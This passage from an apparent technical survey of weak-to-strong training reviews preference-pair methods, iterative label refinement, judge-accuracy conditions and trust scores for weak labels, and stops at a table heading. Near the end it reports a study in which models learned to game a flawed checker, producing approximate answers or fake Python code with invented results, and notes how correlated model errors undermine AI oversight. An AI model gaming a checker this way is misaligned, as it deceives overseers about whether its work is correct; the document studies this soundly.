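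Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model adds 5 to 10 without doubling the 10 first, and answers 15. The strong model's solutions double 10 before adding 5 and reach 25, one directly and another using algebra, with x for Bob's roommates. The weak model's solution becomes the rejected answer, so training makes this mistake less likely.

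Training always favours the strong model's most common final answer, whatever the weak model answers. The weak model's solution can be on either side of the comparison. If the most common answer is right, the pair favours a right answer over a wrong one, but if it is wrong, the pair favours a wrong answer and may reject a correct solution from the weak model. In the roommates problem, this would happen if the strong model overlooked "twice" in eight of its ten solutions and the weak model did not.

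The method therefore depends on the threshold τ to exclude questions that the strong model consistently gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that a majority vote often did worse than a single answer, and that agreement among a few samples did not identify the problems where this happened. Raising τ would not reliably remove the bad pairs on such problems.

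### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Yang and colleagues trained on the pairs with DPO and, separately, with a related method called ORPO.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b as supervisor | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
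| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, DPO added 2.57 to 8.49 points and ORPO added 3.79 to 7.88. The largest gains somewhat overstate the second stage's contribution. With Gemma-2b, the second stage started from a model that scored 56.03%, although another first-stage model had already reached 60.12%. Compared with the best first-stage model, the better of the two methods added 4.40 points with both Gemma-2b and Llama2-7b, and 3.79 with Mistral-7b. These are still clear improvements, each equal to 50 to 58 more correct answers on the test set. With Mistral-7b, the final model slightly exceeded the strong ceiling of 71.95%.

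On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the strong model fell to 11.6%, equal to the weak floor. ORPO raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or five to eleven questions out of 500. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, although accuracy rose with all three supervisors. With Gemma-2b, ORPO reached 16.0%, only two questions better than the best first-stage model.

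Yang and colleagues also report that after ORPO the strong model beat the strong ceiling on the hardest MATH problems (levels 4 and 5). They take this as evidence for learning from wrong answers. But the ceiling over the whole test was 17.8%, higher than any of the ORPO results, so these models must have done worse than the ceiling on the easier problems. The ceiling also comes from a different kind of training, which uses no preference pairs.

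### Why ORPO did better on MATH

ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimisation, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024). It combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty for giving the rejected answer high odds. The loss for one pair, as *RainbowPO* (2024) sets it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_+\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_+\mid x)}{1-p(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_-\mid x)}{1-p(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

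Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long answers don't count as less probable just because they are long. Each fraction is the odds of an answer, its probability divided by the probability of not producing it. If p is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 4 and 1, and σ is 0.8. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts relative to the SFT term. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model.

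ORPO's SFT term probably explains much of the difference on MATH. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even when both answers become less probable. For example, it falls if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. ORPO's SFT term counteracts this because it falls only when the preferred answer becomes more probable. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found DPO hurt performance on MATH because it lacks such a term.

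However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term. They tried three values of λ for ORPO and used a learning rate three times as high as for DPO. The pairs on MATH were also less reliable, since the strong model solved only about one test problem in seven. When a pair favours a wrong answer, ORPO's SFT term trains the model directly on that answer.

### A harder test on OlympicArena

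The second stage had its largest effect, relative to the first, on OlympicArena. Yang and colleagues consider this test closer to the future situation they have in mind, because the supervisor had not been trained on ground truth for the task and the training questions came without solutions.

The model carried forward from the first stage scored 11.82%, the same as its supervisor. Training it on preference pairs raised its score to 15.65%, compared with 12.46% for plain training on all the weak labels. The difference of ten questions out of 313 is encouraging, but too small to rule out chance. There was no strong ceiling for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the strong model's ability the method recovered.

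### Pairs without the weak model

Since the strong model decides which answer is better, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the pairs need the weak model's solutions. With Llama2-7b as supervisor on GSM8K, they paired two of the strong model's own solutions, one with its most common answer and one with a less common answer. DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy slightly, from 62.62% to 62.40%, while DPO on pairs that included the weak model's solutions raised it to 66.19%.

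Their explanation is that these pairs give the model little new information, because it already gives the preferred answer most often and preference optimisation is about ranking answers. This is plausible but incomplete. DPO measures change from the starting model, so at the beginning of training it pushes equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly. Making a common answer more common could also be useful, because the model would then give it more reliably when it answers only once.

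Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found this kind of gain without a weak supervisor in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 3 8B write eight solutions to each question, then paired one that gave the most common answer with one that gave the least common. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 41.17% to 63.91%, almost the 64.29% that a similar method reached with ground truth. SFT on the most common answers reached 56.71%, so the pairs helped more than just training the model on its own best guesses.

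Several differences could explain why the same idea worked for Prasad and colleagues but not for Yang and colleagues. Prasad and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, so it had more room to improve. They added an SFT term to DPO, trained for ten passes through the data instead of one, and generated new questions for the second round. They also weighted each pair by the difference between the two answers' shares of the votes. With eight samples, a pair with votes of seven and one has a weight of 0.75, while a pair with votes of four and three has a weight of 0.125. Weighting added 2.5 points in the first round on GSM8K. Although the training data had no ground truth, the researchers used about 800 questions with known answers to choose settings and decide when to stop.

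As in filtering for SFT, a higher threshold gives more accurate pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, requiring half the votes gave 1,800 pairs and raised accuracy from 14.46% to 17.36% after one round. Requiring 70% left only about 700 pairs, and accuracy rose only to 14.76%. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 60% lies between these two settings.

Self-generated pairs can therefore work, and the loss of 0.22 points comes from one model that had already been through two rounds of SFT. That loss does suggest that weak solutions add something in Yang and colleagues' setting. They may show the strong model specific mistakes to avoid, as in the roommates example. Or the strong model may simply learn to write less like a weaker one. When the weak model is often wrong, most of its solutions become the rejected answers in the preference pairs, and training then moves the strong model away from the weak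 model's solutions in general.

### Better answers against worse ones

In *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a method on this second possibility. They assumed that a fine-tuned model usually answers better than the same model did before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama2-13b on 6,400 riddles, brainteasers and other puzzles with human-written explanations. Both versions of the model then answered 6,400 puzzles without known answers. For each puzzle, the fine-tuned model's answer was the positive example and the original model's was the negative one.

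The researchers prompted the fine-tuned model to compare the two answers in each pair for relevance, coherence and detail. They kept a pair only if the model rated its own answer higher, then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO. In the next round, the newly trained model supplied the positive examples and its predecessor the negative ones.

Accuracy on PuzzleBen, the collection from which the puzzles came, rose from 10.38% for the original model to 17.33% after SFT, 28.11% after one round of DPO and 37.82% after two. Without the comparison step, it stayed at about 18.3% in both rounds. This is a very large effect for a filter that compares a model's answers with those of an earlier version without checking them against known solutions. The test questions come with answer options, so 10.38% is low even for guessing, and part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected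 form.

The method also relies on ground truth at the start, since people wrote the explanations for the first 6,400 puzzles. Tong and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the method remains stable over many rounds. They suggest mixing in some human-labelled data in each round as a safeguard.

The clearest evidence that a difference in quality can be enough came a year later. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer the same questions, then trained a third, larger model to prefer the better small model's answers. They assumed that the larger of the two small models was better and did not check individual answers. This assumption matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs.

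They first tested the idea on the number of bold headings in a reply, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B produced 5.9 on average. SFT on replies with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. But DPO on pairs where the preferred reply had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1. Preference pairs evidently determine the direction of the change but not its size. A strong model can therefore surpass both answers in a pair, but training can also exaggerate an accidental difference between them.

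The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average to 63.4. Training it instead on its developers' preference data, which they made with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised the average to 63.0.

Some of this improvement isn't weak-to-strong learning, because Qwen 2.5 3B was stronger on MATH than the larger model it was helping to train. It scored 63.1 and the larger model scored only 31.2, though their averages across benchmarks were about the same. Qwen 2.5 1.5B paired with the 0.5B version is a clearer example of weak-to-strong learning. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2, well below the larger model's 76.0, but the preference pairs raised the larger model's score to 79.8.

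One of their experiments closely resembles the case where Yang and colleagues reject a weak solution. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, without any check of which were correct. Its average on eight benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, while training with the preference reversed lowered it by 0.7. A general difference in quality therefore helps a little by itself. Yang and colleagues' gains were much larger, but their strong model had far less training to begin with, so the comparison can't show how much of those gains came from correcting specific mistakes.

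Geng and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Let α₀ measure how well the student's boundary lines up with the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Let α₊ and α₋ measure the same for the teachers that supply the preferred and rejected labels. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves with high probability if

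$$(\alpha_+-\alpha_-)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where s measures how far the student's errors line up with the difference between the two teachers' errors. Only the gap between the teachers matters on the left-hand side, so both can be worse than the student. But the useful signal shrinks as the student gets better. The factor 1 − α₀² is 0.64 when α₀ is 0.6, and only 0.19 when α₀ is 0.9.

If the models' errors are unrelated, s is close to zero in high dimensions and most pairs of teachers will help. An error that both teachers share equally cancels out, so it does no harm. A pair can do harm if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models have more errors in common, which suggests that this may often happen, though the theorem doesn't cover language models.

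Preference pairs that differ in quality don't always improve the student. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32B or 14B versions. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable, the same weakness of DPO that may have caused the losses on MATH. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then unlearns good behaviour.

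Other methods give weak models a larger part in deciding which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method by Cui and colleagues in which several weak models score each candidate answer by the probability they assign it. The answer with the highest combined score becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, such as 34,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and then labels the remaining pairs for the strong model. These methods avoid relying on the strong model's most common answer, but the preference pairs include any errors the weak models make in scoring or labelling.

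*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares models while the answers are being generated. It gets better training data from weak models by using contrastive decoding, which favours words to which one model assigns a much higher probability than another does. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) similarly compares a strong and a weak teacher on each token that the student might write, but this is distillation because it needs a strong teacher.

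### Weak teachers that improve with the student

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains both the weak and strong models, whereas the methods so far improve the strong model and leave the weak ones unchanged. The method, multi-agent contrastive preference optimisation, is for chatbot replies that should be helpful and harmless, which have no single final answer to compare. The weak teachers were Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, and the strong student was Llama2-70b.

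The positive examples come from the other models. For the student, each teacher writes a reply, and the researchers choose the one that the student predicts best, as measured by lowest perplexity. For the teachers, the positive example is the student's reply. The negative examples come from a copy of the model in training that has been fine-tuned to write bad replies. The researchers fine-tune a copy of each teacher on examples of bad replies, then fine-tune a copy of the student on what those bad teachers write. The bad copies stay fixed while the student and teachers go through three rounds of DPO with an added SFT term.

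Lyu and colleagues reason that a model can learn something new from other models' replies, but most needs to avoid its own bad ones. The perplexity filter partly works against learning something new, because it selects the teacher's reply closest to what the student would already write. It also doesn't directly test whether a reply is helpful or harmless.

A separate reward model scored the results on three datasets. Plain SFT on weak labels averaged 49.41, or 49.07 with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss added. MACPO reached 59.47 after one round, 67.35 after two and 67.85 after three. The best competing method, in which the strong model rates its own replies and learns from the ratings, peaked at 56.57 in its second round and then declined. Human judges preferred MACPO's replies to that method's in 56% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and judged them worse in 11% to 19%.

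With one teacher, the student's scores began to fall after the second round on all three datasets, but with three teachers they kept rising, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to more varied positive examples. Keeping the teachers fixed also lowered the student's scores. When the researchers replaced the teachers' replies with the student's own, performance declined from the second round onwards. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for pairs that came entirely from the strong model.

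The two studies differ on where the negative examples should come from. Yang and colleagues improved the strong model by rejecting the weak model's mistakes, whereas Lyu and colleagues got much worse results when they replaced the student's own bad replies with the weak teachers'. But the tasks are very different, and the negatives differ in kind. A less common answer to a maths problem may be an occasional slip, or even correct, while a model trained to behave badly gives bad replies on purpose-built data. MACPO needs labelled examples of bad replies as well as good ones to get started, which makes it more demanding than it first appears.

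## Letting the weak supervisor choose between old and new answers

Yang and colleagues use the strong model's most common answer to decide which solution to prefer. Ye and colleagues' iterative label refinement (ILR) has the weak supervisor choose instead. For each question, the supervisor compares the answer in the training data with a new one from the strong model. If it prefers the new answer, that answer replaces the old one. The strong model then trains on the revised data.

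The method assumes that judging an answer is easier than writing one, even for a supervisor that often gets the task wrong itself. The strong model may also be the wrong judge of its own answers, because a model can produce a good answer without being able to identify it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate that the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

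### One round, step by step

A round of ILR starts from a dataset of questions and answers. In the first round, all the answers are weak labels.

1. The researchers split the dataset into two equal halves.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the strong model on each half.
3. Each copy writes one new answer to every question in the half it has not seen.
4. The weak supervisor compares each new answer with the one in the dataset and chooses between them.
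5. The new answers that it chose replace the old ones, up to a fraction α of the whole dataset. If more qualify, the researchers take those the supervisor is most confident about.
6. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on the whole revised dataset, which is also the starting point for the next round.

With α = 0.15, the value used in most experiments, at most 150 of every 1,000 answers can change in one round. When Ye and colleagues tried other values on GSM8K, the labels improved too slowly at 0.05, and larger values made the model's accuracy less stable from round to round. However, the exact choice did not matter much.

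In step 3, called cross-labelling, each copy of the strong model answers the questions in the half of the data it was not trained on. Without this step, most of the round would be wasted, because a model trained on a question with the answer 15 is likely to answer 15 when it sees the question again, whether or not 15 is right. The strong model's answers are worth proposing on questions it has not trained on, because it outperforms its supervisor there. Cross-labelling stops a copy from repeating individual wrong labels, but it does little about a kind of mistake that the supervisor makes in both halves, because each copy can learn it from its own half.

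Retraining from the original model in step 6, as Yang and colleagues did in their SFT rounds, has a similar purpose. Once a wrong label is removed from the dataset, it can no longer affect the next model, whereas DPO has to undo what the model learned from it. The retrained model can also end up very different from the first one. Ye and colleagues found that after a single round, ILR had changed the model much more than DPO had. Each round takes about as much computation as two ordinary SFT runs, because it trains two copies on half the data each and one on all of it.

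In the experiments without people, the judge in step 4 is a small model fine-tuned to choose between two answers. To train it, Ye and colleagues saved ten versions of the weak supervisor from different points in its training. These versions answered questions with known solutions, and the judge learned to pick the known solution over the weak supervisor's attempt. During ILR, however, one of the two answers comes from a larger model, and both may be wrong. The researchers skip pairs of maths solutions with the same final answer and pairs of database queries that return the same result.

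### How it compares with DPO

Ye and colleagues compared ILR with DPO in four settings. On GSM8K, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B in one setting, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B in another. In the third, Gemma 2B supervised Llama 3 70B on BIRD, where the model answers questions by writing SQL database queries. In the fourth, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that a model should refuse.

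Both methods started from the same model, fine-tuned on weak labels, and used the same judge. For DPO, the strong model wrote six answers to each question, the researchers formed three pairs from them, and the judge chose the better answer in each pair.

ILR did better in all four settings, while DPO brought little or no improvement over SFT and sometimes made the model worse. The paper gives exact figures for the smaller GSM8K setting.

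| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.91 | 35.20 | 34.62 | 34.12 |
| DPO with cross-labelling | 36.24 | 35.61 | 34.57 | 33.43 |
| DPO on pairs of weak labels and model answers | 36.26 | 36.24 | 35.38 | 34.82 |
| ILR | 36.47 | 37.38 | 38.51 | 37.88 |

After one round, ILR led plain DPO by 0.6 points. By the fourth round the lead was 3.8 points, nearly half of it because DPO had gotten worse. The gains are modest in the other settings too. In the published graphs, all the results for both methods are within about six points of each other on GSM8K with the larger models, and within about eight on BIRD and SaferPaca. SFT on ground truth did much better than SFT on weak labels in every setting, so improvements of this size leave much of the strong model's ability unused.

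The version of DPO in the third row of the table uses nearly the same information as ILR, because the judge compares a weak label with an answer from the strong model. Its accuracy still fell over four rounds, so how the researchers used the judge's choices seems to matter more than which answers they gave it to compare. The choices also had some value, since replacing labels without any comparisons lowered accuracy in all four settings.

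The test was reasonably fair to DPO. Ye and colleagues trained it on only the 15% of comparisons that the judge was most confident about, because using all of them lowered accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%. They also tried three variants of DPO, two of which are meant to tolerate wrong preferences. The best variant reached 35.30% after four rounds, better than plain DPO but below ILR. However, none of the variants adds an SFT term, and ORPO, which has one, avoided DPO's losses on MATH in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

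The trouble with DPO seems to come from combining it with poor comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, but their preferences came from the strong model's majority answer, which is often right on grade-school maths. DPO also improved Ye and colleagues' models when they replaced the weak judge with a perfect one that checked answers against ground truth.

### Why no setting of β solves the problem

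Ye and colleagues varied β, which limits how far DPO moves the model, from 0.01 to 10 on GSM8K. They used comparisons that came entirely from the weak judge, entirely from the perfect judge, or half from each.

With the perfect judge, a smaller β gave better results, because correcting the mistakes learned from weak labels required large changes. With the weak judge, a small β reduced accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. A large β limits the damage from wrong comparisons, but it limits the corrections just as much, because the DPO loss doesn't distinguish right comparisons from wrong ones.

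A weak judge tends to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so its errors cancel out less over thousands of pairs than random errors would. Ye and colleagues think this is why the variants of DPO designed for noisy preferences helped so little, since those variants assume that preferences are flipped at random.

ILR has no β, and it uses the judge's choices less directly than DPO does. A wrong choice in ILR puts one wrong answer into the dataset, and the original weak-to-strong experiments showed that SFT can tolerate a fair number of those. In DPO, a wrong choice trains the model to lower the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

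DPO can make a model worse at its task even when the comparisons come from an ordinary preference dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As training moved the models further from their starting points, GPT-4's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell. This is called overoptimisation, where a model keeps improving on the training objective after it has stopped improving at the task. With weak regularisation (a small β), most models performed best after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

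*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later reported a similar pattern. With β at 0.01, existing methods performed best after training on 30–40% of the data and then declined, while a new method, IS-DPO, held steady or kept improving. Stopping training early would be simpler, but choosing the best point to stop normally requires ground truth, as it did in the first weak-to-strong experiments.

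### A trial with hurried workers

A small model is a rough stand-in for a fallible person, so Ye and colleagues also ran a study with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday chatbot requests, with one to two minutes for each answer. Workers then compared pairs of answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. The strong model was Llama 3 70B, and each method ran for two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each.

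Some workers gave poor answers because of the time limit. One worker, asked to explain what a random forest is, described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. The strong model explained that a random forest is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and the worker who compared the two answers chose the model's.

ILR improved the model steadily over the two rounds, as measured by how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to reference answers. With DPO, the model improved quickly and then levelled off when β was small, and improved slowly when β was large. The comparison between values of β isn't entirely fair, because the workers judged answers from the model trained with β = 0.1 and the researchers reused those judgements for the other values. In the second round, the other models therefore learned from comparisons of answers they had not generated.

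Ye and colleagues point out that these results most resemble their simulations with poor labels but reliable comparisons. People in a hurry could still tell which of two answers to an everyday request was better. The study is therefore good evidence that comparisons can repair badly written training data. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the comparisons are unreliable too, which is the harder case and the one ILR was designed for.

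In both rounds, workers preferred the model's new answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions, but they chose fewer new answers in the second round than in the first. The drop didn't slow the refinement, because the researchers had set α to 0.1, which capped replacements at 100 of the 1,000 answers per round, and more than 100 qualified each time. A continued decline could limit refinement over a longer run. Ye and colleagues suggest that workers may have chosen fewer new answers because the model's answers had become too complex for hurried workers to assess, or because the new answers were no longer consistently better than the old ones.

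Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who lacks time differs from one who lacks the expertise to judge an answer. The worker who compared the two accounts of random forests only had to recognise a sensible explanation, but someone supervising a proof or a large program may not be able to recognise a correct one even with unlimited time. The researchers suggest competition maths or coding as a better test.

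Their other main reservation is that they tested only DPO, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Newer work on reinforcement learning suggests that the outcome may depend heavily on the strong model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching answers, some of which were deliberately wrong. Qwen models still improved at maths and science. But once half or more of the answers were wrong, Llama models did clearly worse on maths, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. SFT on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning allowed a small Llama model to learn where it had previously failed.

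### When a round improves the labels

According to Ye and colleagues, the accuracy of the data will increase as long as the supervisor chooses the better answer more than half the time. A simplified model of one round gives a more exact condition. It depends on three numbers:

- a, the share of current labels that are right;
- s, the share of the strong model's proposals that are right;
- j, the chance that the judge chooses correctly when exactly one of the two answers is right.

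Suppose that all three are independent and that every proposal the judge prefers goes into the dataset, with no cap. If both answers are right, or both are wrong, accuracy stays the same whichever one the judge chooses. A label improves when the old answer is wrong, the new one is right and the judge chooses correctly. It gets worse when the old answer is right, the new one is wrong and the judge makes a mistake. The change in label accuracy is therefore

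$$\Delta a=(1-a)\,s\,j-a\,(1-s)(1-j)$$

Suppose the old answers to 1,000 questions are right 40% of the time (a = 0.4) and the new answers 50% of the time (s = 0.5), with only the new answer right on 300 questions and only the old one right on 200. A judge that picks the right answer 60% of the time in these cases (j = 0.6) accepts 180 of the 300 good replacements and 80 of the 200 bad ones, so 100 more answers are right and accuracy rises by 0.10. With j = 0.4, the judge accepts 120 good replacements and 120 bad ones. Accuracy stays the same even though the judge is wrong more often than right, because the new answers are more accurate than the old ones.

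Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy of the judge:

$$j^{*}=\frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s)+(1-a)s}$$

When labels and proposals are equally accurate, the judge must be right more than half the time to improve the data, which matches the condition in the paper. If the proposals are more accurate than the labels, a judge that does worse than chance can still help. If the labels are more accurate, the judge needs to beat chance by some margin. For example, with label accuracy a = 0.6, proposal accuracy s = 0.5 and judge accuracy j = 0.55, the judge accepts 110 good replacements and 135 bad ones per 1,000 examples, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

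The labels can become more accurate than the proposals, because a good judge keeps the better answers from both. If the proposals stayed at 50% accuracy, the break-even value of j would equal a, so a judge that is right 60% of the time could raise label accuracy to 60% but no further. Going beyond that would require a better judge or better proposals, and the purpose of retraining each round is to improve the proposals.

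Something like this may have happened in the GSM8K experiment with Mistral 7B. In the published graphs, label accuracy rises from about 34% to about 40% over six rounds, while the retrained model's test accuracy never exceeds about 38.5%. If the labels were 40% correct and the proposals 37%, the judge would need to be right 53% of the time. The paper's condition is only slightly too lenient in that case, but the difference would matter for a judge that is barely better than chance.

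Independence is a simplification here, as it was for the agreement filter. When the two models tend to get the same questions right, the break-even point moves further from 50%. If 60% of the labels and 50% of the proposals are correct, independence would make both right on 300 questions in 1,000, and the judge would have to be right 60% of the time to avoid making the labels worse. If both are right on 400 instead, only the old answer is right on 200 questions and only the new one on 100, so the judge has to be right two thirds of the time. When the proposals are more accurate than the labels, the same overlap lowers the accuracy the judge needs.

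Once the cap α is reached, only the judge's most confident choices count. If confidence is a reasonable guide to correctness, the replacements will then be more accurate than j alone implies. The rise from 32% to 36% when DPO used only the most confident comparisons suggests that confidence was a useful guide on GSM8K.

Feng and colleagues derive a related condition for a judge that discards labels instead of replacing them. It covers a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let φ be the chance that the judge keeps a right label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds if the share of wrong labels is below

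$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

For a judge that is right with probability j on both kinds of label, φ is j, ψ is 1 − j, and p⋆ is j. A judge that is right 60% of the time can therefore select usable training data from a dataset in which just under 60% of the labels are wrong. If more than 60% are wrong, most of the labels it keeps are also wrong, and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. This switch would be less abrupt for open-ended answers, because they can be wrong in many ways rather than just one. Feng and colleagues also found that Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting among summaries that Llama 2 had written, so a judge's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will choose.

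### When the judge's mistakes follow a pattern

A single value of j hides the fact that a judge can make two different mistakes. It can reject a good replacement or accept a bad one. Let r be the rate at which it accepts good replacements and f the rate at which it accepts bad ones. A round then helps if

$$(1-a)\,s\,r>a\,(1-s)\,f$$

When labels and proposals are equally accurate, this reduces to r > f. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition in *Rate or Fate?* for reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. In their mathematical model, if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, training eventually succeeds, and a poorer checker only slows it down. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often, the model gets steadily worse. In experiments with a small Qwen model learning to write Python code, the switch from improving to getting worse came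 where the theory predicted.

That is encouraging for weak judges, but the researchers added the errors at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a checker that accepted every right answer and certain wrong ones. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, the models learned to give approximate answers. After about 50 steps the checker accepted nearly every answer, and accuracy stopped improving well below its normal level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. Their accuracy fell almost to zero, even though very few wrong answers contained the word when training began.

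A judge's accuracy before training can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later. ILR has the same weakness in principle. The proposals the judge prefers enter the dataset, the next model learns from them, and its proposals are then more likely to have whatever feature misled the judge. This should happen much more slowly than in reinforcement learning, because each question gets only one proposal per round and α limits how many can be accepted. There was no sign of collapse in six rounds on GSM8K, though that is not a long test.

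A biased judge can still be useful. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression on generated data that a biased checker has filtered. Filtering reduces the random error in the estimate but can add bias, so training improves the estimate only if the reduction is larger than the added bias. Generating more data further reduces the random error but not the bias.

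A more specific reason to doubt independence in Ye and colleagues' simulations is that the judge and the supervisor that wrote the weak labels are built on the same small model. A mistake that the supervisor makes naturally may also look right to the judge. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, only the new answer is right on 300. Suppose the judge shares the supervisor's misunderstanding on half of these and always keeps the old label, but is right 60% of the time everywhere else. It now accepts 90 good replacements instead of 180 and still accepts 80 bad ones, so the gain drops from ten percentage points to one.

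Using a different model as the judge could reduce this overlap, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives reasons to expect only a limited reduction. It found that question difficulty explains little of the growing similarity between capable models' mistakes, and that this similarity is stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the natural candidates for judges. It also warns that a panel of several such models could reinforce their shared biases.

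## Trust scores for weak labels and chains of successive teachers

The judge in ILR receives only the written answers, whereas the small network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues takes the weak supervisor's internal activations as input. Earlier studies had found that these activations often differ between right and wrong answers, even when the written answer shows no sign of the error.

### How a trust function works

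Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the network a trust function. It gives each weak label a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the label is correct.

1. The weak supervisor answers questions for which the researchers have ground truth.
2. For each answer, the researchers record the supervisor's last hidden state, the list of numbers that its final layer produces at the last token of the answer.
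3. They train the trust function to predict from this list whether the answer was right.
4. The supervisor answers the target questions, which have no known answers, and the trust function scores each answer.
5. The strong model trains on the highest-scoring answers.

A common measure of a trust score is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests on chess puzzles with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the last hidden state gave an AUC of 0.96. The first layer and averaging over every token of the answer each gave about 0.77. The last token of the question gave 0.74. The supervisor hasn't written anything at that point, so the trust function probably detects, in part, how hard the question is.

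The ground truth in step 1 comes from a related source. For multiple-choice knowledge questions, the trust function trained on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and scored answers to five other benchmarks. For maths, it trained on MATH and scored answers to the harder problems of OMNI-MATH. The strong models were then tested on AIME, an American maths competition. In chess, all the puzzles came from the website Lichess, so the trust function didn't have to transfer to a new source.

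However, the format has to stay the same. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried to train a general-purpose version on about a million examples of a model predicting the next token, but it didn't work reliably either.

### Results on knowledge, maths and chess

The researchers compared each strong model with a copy trained on the same number of ground-truth answers. As a formula, their recovery score is

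$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy untrained}}{\text{accuracy after ground-truth training}-\text{accuracy untrained}}\times 100\%$$

The table gives results for the largest strong models. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B for the OLMo2 model, Qwen3-1.7B for maths, and Qwen3-0.6B for the rest.

| Accuracy (%) | Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Maths, Qwen3-8B | Chess, OLMo2-13B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
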